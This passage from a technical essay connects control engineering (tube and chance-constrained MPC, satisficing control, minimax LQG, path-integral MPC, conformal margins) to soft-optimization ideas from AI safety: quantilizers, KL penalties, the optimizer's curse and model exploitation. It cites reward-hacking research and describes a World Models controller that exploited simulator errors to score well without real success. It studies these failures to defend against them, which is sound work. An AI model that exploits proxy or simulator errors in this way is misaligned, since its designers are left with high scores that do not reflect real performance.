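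This is the field's most encouraging result for mild optimization, because an engineer can have a stable, fairly robust controller without asking for the best plan. But the conditions set only a minimum standard, which the optimal plan normally meets too, and Pannocchia and colleagues treat optimal MPC as a special case of suboptimal MPC. With a faster computer, the same controller would find plans closer to the optimum.

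The reason a controller stops optimizing also matters. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy essay, distinguishes an instrumental satisficer, who stops searching because the time is worth more elsewhere, from a genuine one, who would stop even if the time saved had no other use. In suboptimal MPC, the solver stops because the next input is due, so it is an instrumental satisficer.

A margin can make it safe to stop a solver early. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) deals with solvers whose answers may be slightly infeasible as well as suboptimal. If the solver can estimate how far its answer may violate the constraints, the controller can tighten the constraints enough to make the approximate answer acceptable. This margin protects against the solver's own error, so the controller can optimize less.

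### Satisficing control

A smaller line of research took the word *satisficing* directly from Simon. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, argued that an optimal controller is often intractable, or optimal only for an oversimplified measure of performance. Their alternative gives each action one score for how well it serves the goal and another for its cost or hazard. An action is acceptable if the first score is at least b times the second. Usually many actions pass, and a designer may choose any of them.

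Beard, Young and Stirling (2001), in *Nonlinear regulation using the satisficing paradigm*, used such sets to build stable feedback rules. The benefit of an input is the rate at which it reduces a *control Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that some permitted input can always reduce. For a system in which the input sets the speed of x directly, with x²/2 as the measure and x² + u² as the cost, an input is acceptable if

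> −xu ≥ b(x² + u²).

At x = 2 and b = 0.4, this allows every u between −4 and −1. All of these move the state towards zero, so the choice among them does not affect stability. Raising b shrinks the range, and at b = 0.5 only u = −2 remains, which is also the input that minimizes the total of x² + u² over time. In this example b works as a mildness setting, with the optimum at one end. Curtis and Beard (2004), in *Satisficing*, extended the approach to a broad class of stabilizing rules for a known Lyapunov function.

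The controller still has to pick one input from the range. Gouvêa, Lizarralde and Beard, in *Control of Passive Systems using the Satisficing Paradigm*, suggest predicting the state one step ahead and choosing the acceptable input with the lowest predicted cost, as they do in their satellite simulations. This makes the controller an optimizer again, within the satisficing set. Arbital warns that once a system has a set of good options, taking the highest-ranked one is as easy as taking one at random.

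A random choice would not solve everything either. The two scores cover only what the designer put into them, so an acceptable input can still wear out the seal.

"Good enough" can also mean the best performance possible once a safety requirement is met. In *A Satisficing Control Design Framework with Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Han and Modares (2020) design controllers with "good enough" performance and guaranteed safety under disturbances, and note that the safety condition may conflict with performance. Any shortfall in performance then comes from the safety requirement, as in tube MPC.

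The word has since reached language models in a similar sense. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that steers a model's choice of words while it is writing, without retraining it. With helpfulness as the main goal and harmlessness as the secondary one, the problem is roughly:

The objective is to maximize the expected helpfulness score minus β times the distance from the original model, while keeping the expected harmlessness score at or above a threshold.

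The paper cites Simon and calls this *satisficing alignment*. To motivate the threshold, it reports an experiment with 20 responses per prompt from a small open model. A reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring above −12 to be harmless. The paper therefore argues that pushing the score higher is unnecessary. On the same dataset, SITAlign kept to the harmlessness threshold and beat an earlier method for combining several goals by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 rated its answer at least as good.

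SITAlign satisfices on harmlessness and maximizes helpfulness, just as MPC only requires the state to stay within its limits but maximizes the reward. By this usage, even the nominal controller at x = 10 is a satisficer. SITAlign's constraint is also looser than a tube, because it applies to an average. If half of the possible continuations score −4 and half score −20, the average is −12 and the constraint holds. The formula also has no margin for errors in the reward model. The penalty for moving away from the original model restrains the search for helpfulness itself, and it is closer to mild optimization than the thresholds are.

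## Where do robust control and soft optimization share their mathematics?

Robust MPC protects a plan against the worst disturbance in a known set. Two soft optimization methods also protect against a worst case. A quantilizer guards against hidden harm from its actions, and a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, guards against limited errors in the reward. Control engineers use the same penalty to describe noise whose exact distribution they do not know.

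### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* γ, which gives every available action a probability and might describe what careful human traders do. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility U, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws from that part at random. Each action it keeps has probability γ(a)/q, except an action on the boundary, which gets whatever probability is left over. Every other action has probability zero. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

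Suppose that each action also has a cost c(a) ≥ 0 that U leaves out. Since nobody knows c, Taylor required a condition to hold for every possible cost function. If P is the agent's distribution over actions, the condition is

> E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) E_γ[c] for every c ≥ 0.

The theorem states that among all distributions that satisfy this condition, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility. The proof is short:

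1. The condition is equivalent to a cap on each action, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. If some action exceeded its cap, a cost of 1 on that action and 0 on all others would break the condition. Conversely, if every action is within its cap, multiplying each inequality by c(a) and adding them up gives the condition.
2. Under these caps, the way to maximize expected utility is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total is 1. Any other distribution leaves room under the cap of a better action while giving probability to a worse one, so moving some probability upwards would improve it (or leave it equal, if the two actions tie).
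3. The agent reaches a total of 1 when it has used actions with a combined base probability of q. The result is the q-quantilizer.

This is a robust optimization problem in which the uncertain quantity is a cost function. Let the true utility be U − c, and suppose that the expected cost under γ is at most m. The worst cost function puts everything on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, so the agent can count on only

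> E_P[U] − m × (the largest value of P(a)/γ(a)).

For any limit on that ratio, a quantilizer has the highest first term. Some quantilizer therefore has the best worst case, but the value of q that achieves it depends on m.

A comment under the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes the theorem as useful when a safe policy is easy to specify but nobody can say anything about the costs except that they are not negative. The non-negativity condition matters when actions can also have hidden benefits. If the hidden effect of an ordinary action is equally likely to be +100 or −100, the effects average zero under γ, but the harm averages 50 when the benefits are not counted. A 0.1-quantilizer may multiply that harm by ten, to 500 in expectation if single actions can do that much damage, and it is not guaranteed to keep the benefits.

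### One disaster among a thousand actions

In one example, 1,000 actions are equally likely under γ and have estimated utilities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 10. The top-ranked action is a disaster that causes a loss of 100, which U does not include.

| Agent | Average estimated utility | Chance of the disaster | Average after the hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 5.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 |
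| 0.1-quantilizer | 9.5 | 1 in 100 | 8.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10.0 | 1 in 10 | 0.0 |
| Maximizer | 10 | certain | −90 |

The 0.1-quantilizer chooses among the top 100 actions, so it picks the disastrous one with probability 1/100. That is ten times the base rate, the most the theorem permits. The best value of q here is about 0.14, but an engineer needs an estimate of m to find it. If the disaster caused a loss of 10,000, even imitating the base distribution would lose about 5 on average, so the agent should do nothing.

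A tube controller never takes the disastrous action if a listed constraint excludes it with enough margin, but takes it every time if no constraint excludes it, just as it set the reactor's additive flow to the maximum. An engineer can combine the two methods by removing the forbidden actions from γ and quantilizing over the rest.

Drawing ten actions from γ and taking the best is a simple way to get a similar result. It never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it is under γ, so it satisfies the condition for q = 0.1. The disaster has a probability just under 1%, and the average estimated utility is 9.1 instead of 9.5. When only one action in a billion is useful, sampling becomes impractical and the agent has to search. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments of a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization.

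### Many decisions in a row

Repetition weakens the guarantee. An agent that faces the same choice 100 times has a 63% chance of picking the disastrous action at least once, compared with 10% under the base distribution.

The problem is worse if the harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a seal fails only after ten inputs in a row from the top tenth of the ranking. If the base distribution picks each input independently, the seal fails once in ten billion runs of ten steps. An agent that 0.1-quantilizes each input separately makes it fail every time. If the agent ranks whole ten-step plans and draws one from the top tenth, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the seal fails in at most one run in a billion. But an MPC controller draws a new plan after every step, which removes this protection.

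*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies sequences in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. It makes a stronger assumption, that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for individual steps. The seal violates this assumption unless the state includes how worn the seal is. The paper's main practical result is a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

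### The identity behind KL penalties

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between its own probabilities and the base ones. KL divergence, which control engineers usually call *relative entropy*, is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

> KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/γ(a)).

It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For a quantilizer, it equals log(1/q), or 2.3 when q = 0.1.

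Now let μ be a nominal distribution, J any bounded quantity that depends on a random outcome, and τ > 0 a price per unit of divergence. Then

> max over ν of { E_ν[J] − τ KL(ν‖μ) } = τ log E_μ[e^(J/τ)].

Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a direct proof for the case τ = 1. To prove the general version in the same way, define a tilted distribution

> ν* = μ e^(J/τ)/Z, where Z = E_μ[e^(J/τ)].

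Taking logarithms gives J = τ log Z + τ log(ν*/μ). Putting this into the left-hand side turns the expression in braces into

> τ log Z − τ KL(ν‖ν*).

The last term is never positive, and it is zero only when ν = ν*. So the maximum is τ log Z, and the tilted distribution achieves it.

*Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) takes the identity from a 1996 paper by Dai Pra and colleagues, and *Stein Variational Model Predictive Control* (2020) calls it the Donsker–Varadhan principle. The identity has two uses here, because ν can describe either the noise a controller faces or the actions an agent chooses.

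### When the noise is uncertain

Let J be the controller's cost and μ the nominal distribution of the noise. The left-hand side is then the worst expected cost if an adversary may change the noise distribution but pays τ per unit of divergence. The right-hand side has no adversary. It is the *risk-sensitive* cost, which averages an exponential of J and so gives extra weight to bad outcomes. When τ is large, it is close to

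> E[J] + Var(J)/(2τ).

A controller that dislikes variance is therefore also robust to errors in its noise model.

Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) built a control method on this in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*. The engineer sets a limit on how far the true noise distribution may diverge from the nominal one, and the controller minimizes the worst expected cost within that limit. In the version Petersen describes, the limit is a constant plus a term that grows with the state and the input, much like the total disturbance.

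The solution replaces the limit with a penalty weighted by τ, solves a risk-sensitive problem for each value of τ, and uses the value that gives the lowest bound. For a linear system with quadratic cost, this requires only slightly modified versions of the LQG equations. If τ is too small, the average of the exponentiated cost can be infinite, in which case that τ gives no bound.

Petersen tested the method on an unstable two-state system in which the input may act up to 50% more strongly or weakly than the model assumes. The same kind of error destabilized Doyle's LQG loop. The ordinary LQG controller did slightly better when the model was exact, but the robust controller did much better over the whole range of errors.

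A KL limit can allow distributions worse than any the real error could produce. Petersen gives an example with standard normal noise, a cost equal to half the square of the noise, and a limit of 0.5 on the divergence. If the real error is only a shift in the mean, the worst expected cost is 1. The method gives a bound of 1.57, because the worst distribution within the limit keeps the mean at zero and roughly triples the variance.

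In the running example, noise with standard deviation 0.2 allows a planned state of 9.67 at a 5% risk level. A KL divergence of 0.5 can raise the mean disturbance by one standard deviation, which increases the risk to 26%. The worst distribution within that divergence increases it to 38%. Keeping the risk at or below 5% for every such distribution requires lowering the planned state to 9.04. This requirement is a distributionally robust chance constraint, with KL divergence as the distance.

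The method of Petersen and colleagues bounds an expected cost but does not by itself keep the state below 10. The adversary also cannot assign positive probability to events that have probability zero under the nominal distribution, since the divergence would be infinite. The controller therefore does not account for failures that the engineer's noise model rules out.

### When the penalty applies to the agent's choices

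Replace J with the estimated utility U, and μ with the base distribution γ. The agent now picks the distribution itself, and the best choice is

> P(a) proportional to γ(a) e^(U(a)/τ).

Penalizing an agent for departing from its base distribution softens the optimum. A large penalty keeps the agent near that distribution, and a small one brings it close to maximizing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to score well on a learned model of human preferences, commonly includes such a penalty.

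Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, propose the penalized objective as a theory of decisions under limited resources, in which the agent cannot search all its options. The same formula covers caution about noise. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that

> τ log E_γ[e^(U/τ)]

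approaches the maximum of U as τ shrinks to zero from above, the average as τ becomes very large, and the minimum as τ approaches zero from below. A positive τ describes a soft maximizer, and a negative one describes a pessimist who values an uncertain outcome below its average. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) uses one relative-entropy penalty for both the noise and the randomized inputs.

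Ortega and Lee also proved that the soft maximizer is playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses P, the adversary subtracts a cost C(a) from each action's utility, and the adversary pays a price of

> Σ γ(a) e^(C(a)/τ).

When the agent makes its best choice, the adversary sets the costs so that all actions are equally good. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to sequences of decisions and to other divergences. It derives the set of changed reward functions available to the adversary. For each of them, the agent's expected reward is at least the value of its penalized objective.

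The soft maximizer and the quantilizer are thus both robust to hidden costs, but to different kinds. Under Taylor's condition, a cost of 100 on one action in a thousand uses as much of the budget m as a cost of 0.1 on every action. When costs are weighted exponentially, as they are for the soft maximizer, the rare large cost uses far more of the budget than the small widespread one. The soft maximizer therefore protects against moderate errors across many actions but offers little protection against a rare disaster.

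In the thousand-action example, a soft maximizer with τ = 0.37 has a KL divergence of about 2.3, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. Its average estimated utility is slightly higher, at 9.6, but it takes the disaster 2.7% of the time instead of 1%. If the disaster's estimated utility is 12 instead of 10, the soft maximizer with the same τ takes it 86% of the time, while the quantilizer still takes it 1% of the time because the ranking has not changed.

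A fixed limit on KL divergence, used instead of a penalty, still allows the probability of a rare action to rise sharply. A limit of 2.3 allows a probability of up to 43% for an action with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. For a base probability of one in a billion, it still allows 13%, whereas the 0.1-quantilizer allows at most one in a hundred million. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so a very large increase in one small probability adds little to it.

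Both methods also depend on the base distribution being safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base policy trained to imitate a trusted one. The imitator must assign some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take, because its training data is too limited to rule them out. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator and still be far from the trusted policy. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 0.1%, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it 1% of the time.

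Engineers can also apply worst-case reasoning directly to their beliefs about the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lets an adversary change the believed distribution of an answer's reward, with a penalty for each unit of KL divergence. Suppose that an answer's reward is 10 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%, an average of 9.8. The pessimistic value is 9.4 if the penalty is 10 per unit, and −5.4 if it is 1. The paper points out that this penalty serves a different purpose from the penalty for departing from the base policy, and that the two need not be equal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related method that trains the agent against a worst-case reward function.

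### Path-integral MPC

*Path-integral* MPC applies the softened optimum to whole sequences of inputs. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car near its physical limits for more than 1,700 laps of a dirt track. Their base distribution describes the input sequences that noise alone would produce. The soft optimum gives a sequence with cost S a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(−S/τ).

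The controller cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it does the following at each step:

1. It adds random noise to its current plan and simulates the results, for example 1,200 sequences lasting 2.5 seconds each.
2. It weights each sequence by e^(−S/τ), with a correction because the samples come from around the current plan instead of the base distribution.
3. It takes the weighted average of the sequences as its new plan and smooths it.
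4. It applies the first input and uses the shifted plan as a warm start for the next step.

If three equally likely sequences have costs of 0, 1 and 5, setting τ = 1 gives them weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With τ = 0.1, the lowest-cost sequence gets nearly all the weight.

The controller computes its input as a weighted average of random samples instead of drawing the input at random. Williams and colleagues derive this average as the mean of the normal distribution that best matches the soft optimum. A guarantee about random draws from the soft optimum does not carry over to their average. For example, if half the weight is on sequences that pass an obstacle on the left and half on sequences that pass it on the right, the average sequence may lead straight into the obstacle.

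A quantilizer's base distribution represents behaviour that somebody trusts, whereas in path-integral MPC the base distribution represents noise. Williams and colleagues' controller can also shift this distribution towards its previous plan to make the driving smoother. The penalty then limits how much the plan changes at each step, but the plan can still change a lot over many steps.

*Robust Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2021) adds a tracking controller like the one in tube MPC and then bounds the *free energy*, which summarizes the costs of the sampled sequences from a given state. The real system's free energy is at most the nominal value plus a term that depends on how far apart the real and nominal states are, how steeply the cost changes and how fast the tracking controller converges.

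### The methods side by side

In the table, "KL-regularized control" refers to a penalty on the agent's own choices, and "minimax LQG" refers to the linear form of Petersen and colleagues' method.

| Method | What is uncertain | What is bounded | What must be known | What the controller or agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube MPC | Each disturbance, within a set W | The real state's distance from the plan, and so every listed limit | The model, W and the limits | The best plan within the tightened limits |
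| Chance-constrained MPC | Each disturbance, with a known or estimated distribution | The probability of breaking a listed limit | The model, the limits and enough about the distribution to set the margin | The best plan that meets the risk level |
| Quantilizer | A non-negative cost that the utility leaves out | Expected cost, at most 1/q times that of the base distribution | A base distribution with a low expected cost | A random action from the top fraction q |
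| KL-regularized control | Errors in the reward, at an exponential price | The loss from errors within a set that depends on τ | A base distribution under which large errors are extremely rare | A random action from the softened optimum, or in path-integral MPC an average |
| Minimax LQG | The distribution of the noise | The worst expected cost | The nominal model and a limit on the KL divergence | The feedback rule with the lowest worst-case cost |

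## Does the margin hold when the optimizer searches a learned model?

A tube needs a disturbance set W that bounds the model's error wherever the controller takes the system. If the model is learned, the engineer has to estimate W from the model's past errors on the states and inputs in the data. The optimizer then picks new states and inputs because the model predicts good results there, and some of those results look good only because of the model's error.

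A margin that covers the model's error for most plans can therefore fail almost every time once an optimizer chooses among them. Covering the error for every plan would prevent this, but such a margin is much harder to obtain from data.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the problem for decisions in general. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero, the highest estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

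Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate i and the option with the highest true value j. The estimate of i is at least as high as the estimate of j, and the true value of i is at most the true value of j, so

> estimate of i − value of i ≥ estimate of j − value of j.

The errors don't affect which option is j, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

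If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.54 for ten, 2.5 for 100, and 4.9 for a million.

The curse is weaker if one option is much better than the others, because the optimizer then usually picks it despite the errors. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 instead of 0.85, and with a spacing of three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction; the original paper had 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error. An error shared by all the options adds nothing to the average overestimate, since it doesn't change their ranking.

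Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about what such options are worth. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 then shrinks to 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks to 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2, so the second option is now the better choice. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears on average.

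Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the prior, and suggests *robust satisficing* as an alternative. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable value and chooses the option whose estimate can be too high by the most standard deviations before the true value falls below that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, the first option's true value can be 2.5 below its estimate, or 1.25 standard deviations, and the second's can be 1 below, or 2 standard deviations, so the second ranks higher again. If the minimum is 2, only the first option qualifies. This rule needs no prior, but it does not correct for the number of options either, so among a million options, the one that looks most robust probably has a very lucky estimate.

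### One check and many plans

The same selection undermines safety checks. Suppose an engineer uses a learned model to predict a reactor's peak temperature under 100 plans. Every plan actually peaks just above the limit of 10, and all of them score better than every safe plan. The model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the check requires a predicted peak at least 0.33 below the limit, it wrongly passes each plan 5% of the time. The optimizer will choose an unsafe plan if at least one passes, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

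Keeping the total risk at 5% takes a larger margin, given here in standard deviations:

| Unsafe plans | Chance that at least one passes a 95% check | Margin for a total risk of 5%, normal errors | The same if only the mean and standard deviation are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.6 | 14 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 44 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 5.3 | 4,400 |

If the errors are normally distributed, a million plans need only about three times the margin of a single plan. But there is little reason to expect a learned model's errors to be normal. The model may be accurate near its training data and badly wrong elsewhere, so a few plans may have errors far larger than is typical.

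The example overstates the risk in one respect, because neighbouring plans usually have similar errors. If all 100 errors were identical, the risk would stay at 5%. But it understates the risk when an optimizer follows the gradient of the predicted score, because the optimizer then moves towards favourable errors instead of finding them by chance. The number of plans it has tried therefore understates how hard it has searched.

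The disturbances in chance-constrained MPC do not cause this problem. The search cannot select for a gust of wind that occurs after the controller has chosen its plan, but it can select for a model's error about a particular plan, because that error already exists when the search begins.

The margin holds if the bound on the model's error covers every state and action. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.5 for any plan, a margin of 0.5 rejects all the unsafe plans, however many plans the optimizer tries. The set W in tube MPC is such a bound.

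Testing alone cannot establish such a bound, because the optimizer may choose a point that nobody tested. The engineer also has to assume a limit on how quickly the error can change. If the error is at most 0.2 at test points spaced 0.1 apart, and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then it is at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 anywhere between them. This is easy with one state variable, but with 24 variables and ten test points along each, it takes 10²⁴ tests.

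### Agents that exploit their simulators

Machine learning researchers call this failure *model exploitation*. As *RENEW* (2026) defines it, an agent that optimizes inside an imperfect model can find transitions the model gets wrong and use them to achieve high returns that it does not achieve in the real environment. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an image classifier fail.

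In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks on them to predict what happens next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned simulator, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for the parameters that kept the player alive longest.

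In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish after it had begun to form, but neither trick works in the real game.

The simulator draws each next state at random from a predicted distribution, and a *temperature* setting controls how random the draws are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game:

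| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does. The controller gets a nearly perfect score in the simulator but does no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature adds randomness, which makes exploits harder to find. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulator. Too much randomness makes the simulator so difficult that the controller learns less.

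The added noise resembles a margin because it gives up predicted score for a better real result, but it does not bound anything. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game, which is not an option when a failed test could do serious harm. Scores at that setting also varied widely, with a spread of 556 steps around the average.

Newer systems have the same problem. Many of them plan in a *latent state*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a camera image. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner controlled a robot arm that had to move a cube. In some failures, the gripper missed the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The paper points out that better search cannot fix this, since the plan already scores very well under the model.

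The fix was to run the planner, record what happened, retrain the model on those results, and then retrain the planner. On the harder version of the task, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. False grasps became much rarer with the first model. However, each retraining gives the planner a new model with its own errors, and the paper does not settle when exploitation will return.

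Another approach is to search less widely. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples its candidate plans near the actions of an existing policy, much as a quantilizer draws from a trusted base distribution. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

The optimizer does not always exploit the learned model's errors, however. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of swinging up a two-link pendulum and found only small differences. The paper suggests that its short planning horizon and constant replanning may explain this. That is plausible for a task where the controller can correct a bad prediction one step later, but these features would not help if the first wrong action broke something.

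### Conformal prediction and the condition it needs

An engineer who cannot bound every error can still use *conformal prediction* to calculate from past errors a margin that holds with a stated probability. The method does not assume that the errors are normally distributed or that the model is accurate.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded prediction errors from data not used to train the model. She sorts them by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.4, as the margin. The next error then has at least a 95% chance of being at most 0.4, because it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors and is within the margin if it is among the lowest 95. In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted failure probability α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

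The 95% figure averages over both the possible sets of recorded errors and the next error. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically within two or three percentage points of 95%.

The counting argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent errors from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but errors recorded in summer may not be exchangeable with an error that occurs in winter.

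Planning can break exchangeability even if the weather doesn't change. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for the reactor, and hotter plans yield more. The model predicts the yield correctly and, for 990 of the plans, predicts the peak temperature to within 0.1 degrees. For the other ten, it omits a source of heat and its prediction is 2 degrees too low. An engineer who calibrates on 99 random plans will almost certainly get a margin of at most 0.1 degrees, and that margin covers 99% of the plans.

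Now the optimizer looks for the highest yield among plans with a predicted peak of at most 9.9. An accurately predicted plan can have a real peak as high as 10. But one of the other ten plans may have a predicted peak of 9.9, a real peak of 11.9 and a correspondingly higher yield. The optimizer always picks that plan, so the margin doesn't cover the plan the reactor runs.

Calibrating on more random plans would not help, because the 99% figure is already correct for those. The engineer could instead calibrate on plans that the optimizer has picked. But the new margin would change which plans the optimizer picks next, and their errors would come from a different distribution than the recorded ones.

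### A score that covers every plan

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, deal with selection by changing what they calibrate. Their unit is a whole planning problem, consisting of a map with obstacles, a starting point, a goal region and a time limit. The score of a problem is the largest distance between predicted and real positions at any moment, over *all* plans that solve the problem according to the model:

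> R = sup over feasible plans of max over t of ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖,

where x is the real state, x̂ the predicted one, and "sup" means the smallest upper bound.

They compute this score for a number of sample problems and use conformal prediction to get a threshold. The planner then keeps that distance from every obstacle and from the edge of the goal region. If the new problem's score is below the threshold, all feasible plans stay within the margin, including the one the planner picks. In the reactor example, the score would be 2 instead of 0.1, because one feasible plan among the ten bad ones is enough to raise it. The result applies to any planning method, however hard it searches.

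Nobody can run every feasible plan on a real robot, so Natraj and colleagues approximate the score with ten plans per problem. If one feasible plan in 100 has an unusually large error, ten random plans miss all such plans 90% of the time. The score is then too low, and a strong optimizer may still find one of those plans.

Their experiments do not test this weakness very hard. The same planner, a rapidly-exploring random tree, produced both the ten calibration plans and the final plans. It tries random movements until one branch reaches the goal and does not search for the best path, so the final plans were probably similar to the calibration plans.

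The simulations used 100 problems for calibration and 100 for testing, on maps of 25 by 25 units with five round obstacles. One robot was a vehicle that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted. The other was a simplified quadrotor with random disturbances, modeled by a neural network. In every setting, the error stayed within the threshold more often than the target required. With a target of 90%, every plan the method returned for the quadrotor reached its goal safely. On the same problems, planning without a margin succeeded about 55% of the time. As the target rose, the planner found solutions for fewer problems.

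Natraj and colleagues stress that the promise is "not a per-task guarantee". A 90% guarantee could mean that every problem has a 10% chance of failure, or that nine kinds of problem in ten always go well and the tenth, perhaps one with narrow gaps, always fails. In the second case, the guarantee is no use to someone whose robot works only among narrow gaps.

The planner also returns no plan when none satisfies the constraints with the margin added. The threshold covers 90% of all problems, not 90% of those the planner can solve. If the planner solves only half of the problems, and that half includes all of the 10% that the threshold doesn't cover, the margin is too small for one in five of the returned plans.

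Unlike tube MPC, the method carries out the whole plan without correction, so the margin also has to cover the error that builds up.

### A tube in latent space

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine conformal prediction with robust MPC for robots that see only camera images. Their method, SLS², works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image. A second network predicts the next latent state from the present one and the action.
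2. Conformal prediction turns the second network's errors on recorded transitions into an ellipsoid that should contain the next error with a chosen probability. To cover a whole plan, the method divides the permitted risk equally among the steps.
3. The controller approximates the learned model by a linear one around the plan and computes a tube from these ellipsoids. It uses *system level synthesis*, which optimizes the feedback together with the plan.
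4. A classifier, trained on labelled images, decides which latent states violate the task's safety limit. A second conformal calculation makes the classifier stricter, and the width of the tube tightens the limit further.
5. The whole tube has to stay inside another ellipsoid, which contains about 90% of the recorded latent states.

The last step is meant to stop the optimizer from searching where the model has no data, but it restricts only the states, not the combinations of state and action. In a state that the data covers, the optimizer can still choose any action within the actuator's limits, including one that the robot never took there in the recorded data.

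Nath and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, each from 35 starting points and goals. In the cube task, an arm must carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres. In the rope task, two arms must move a rope over an obstacle. In the reacher task, a two-joint arm must avoid a range of joint angles. The table compares SLS² with a planner that uses the same model and limits but no tube, and with one that has no limits. The ranges cover versions with and without the ellipsoid of familiar states.

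| Task | Planner | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | SLS² | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Cube | Limits, no tube | 25–31% | 86–92% | 22–28% |
| Cube | No limits | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Rope | SLS² | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Rope | Limits, no tube | 69–78% | 92% | 61–69% |
| Rope | No limits | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| Reacher | SLS² | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reacher | Limits, no tube | 100% | 97% | 97% |
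| Reacher | No limits | 0% | 100% | 0% |

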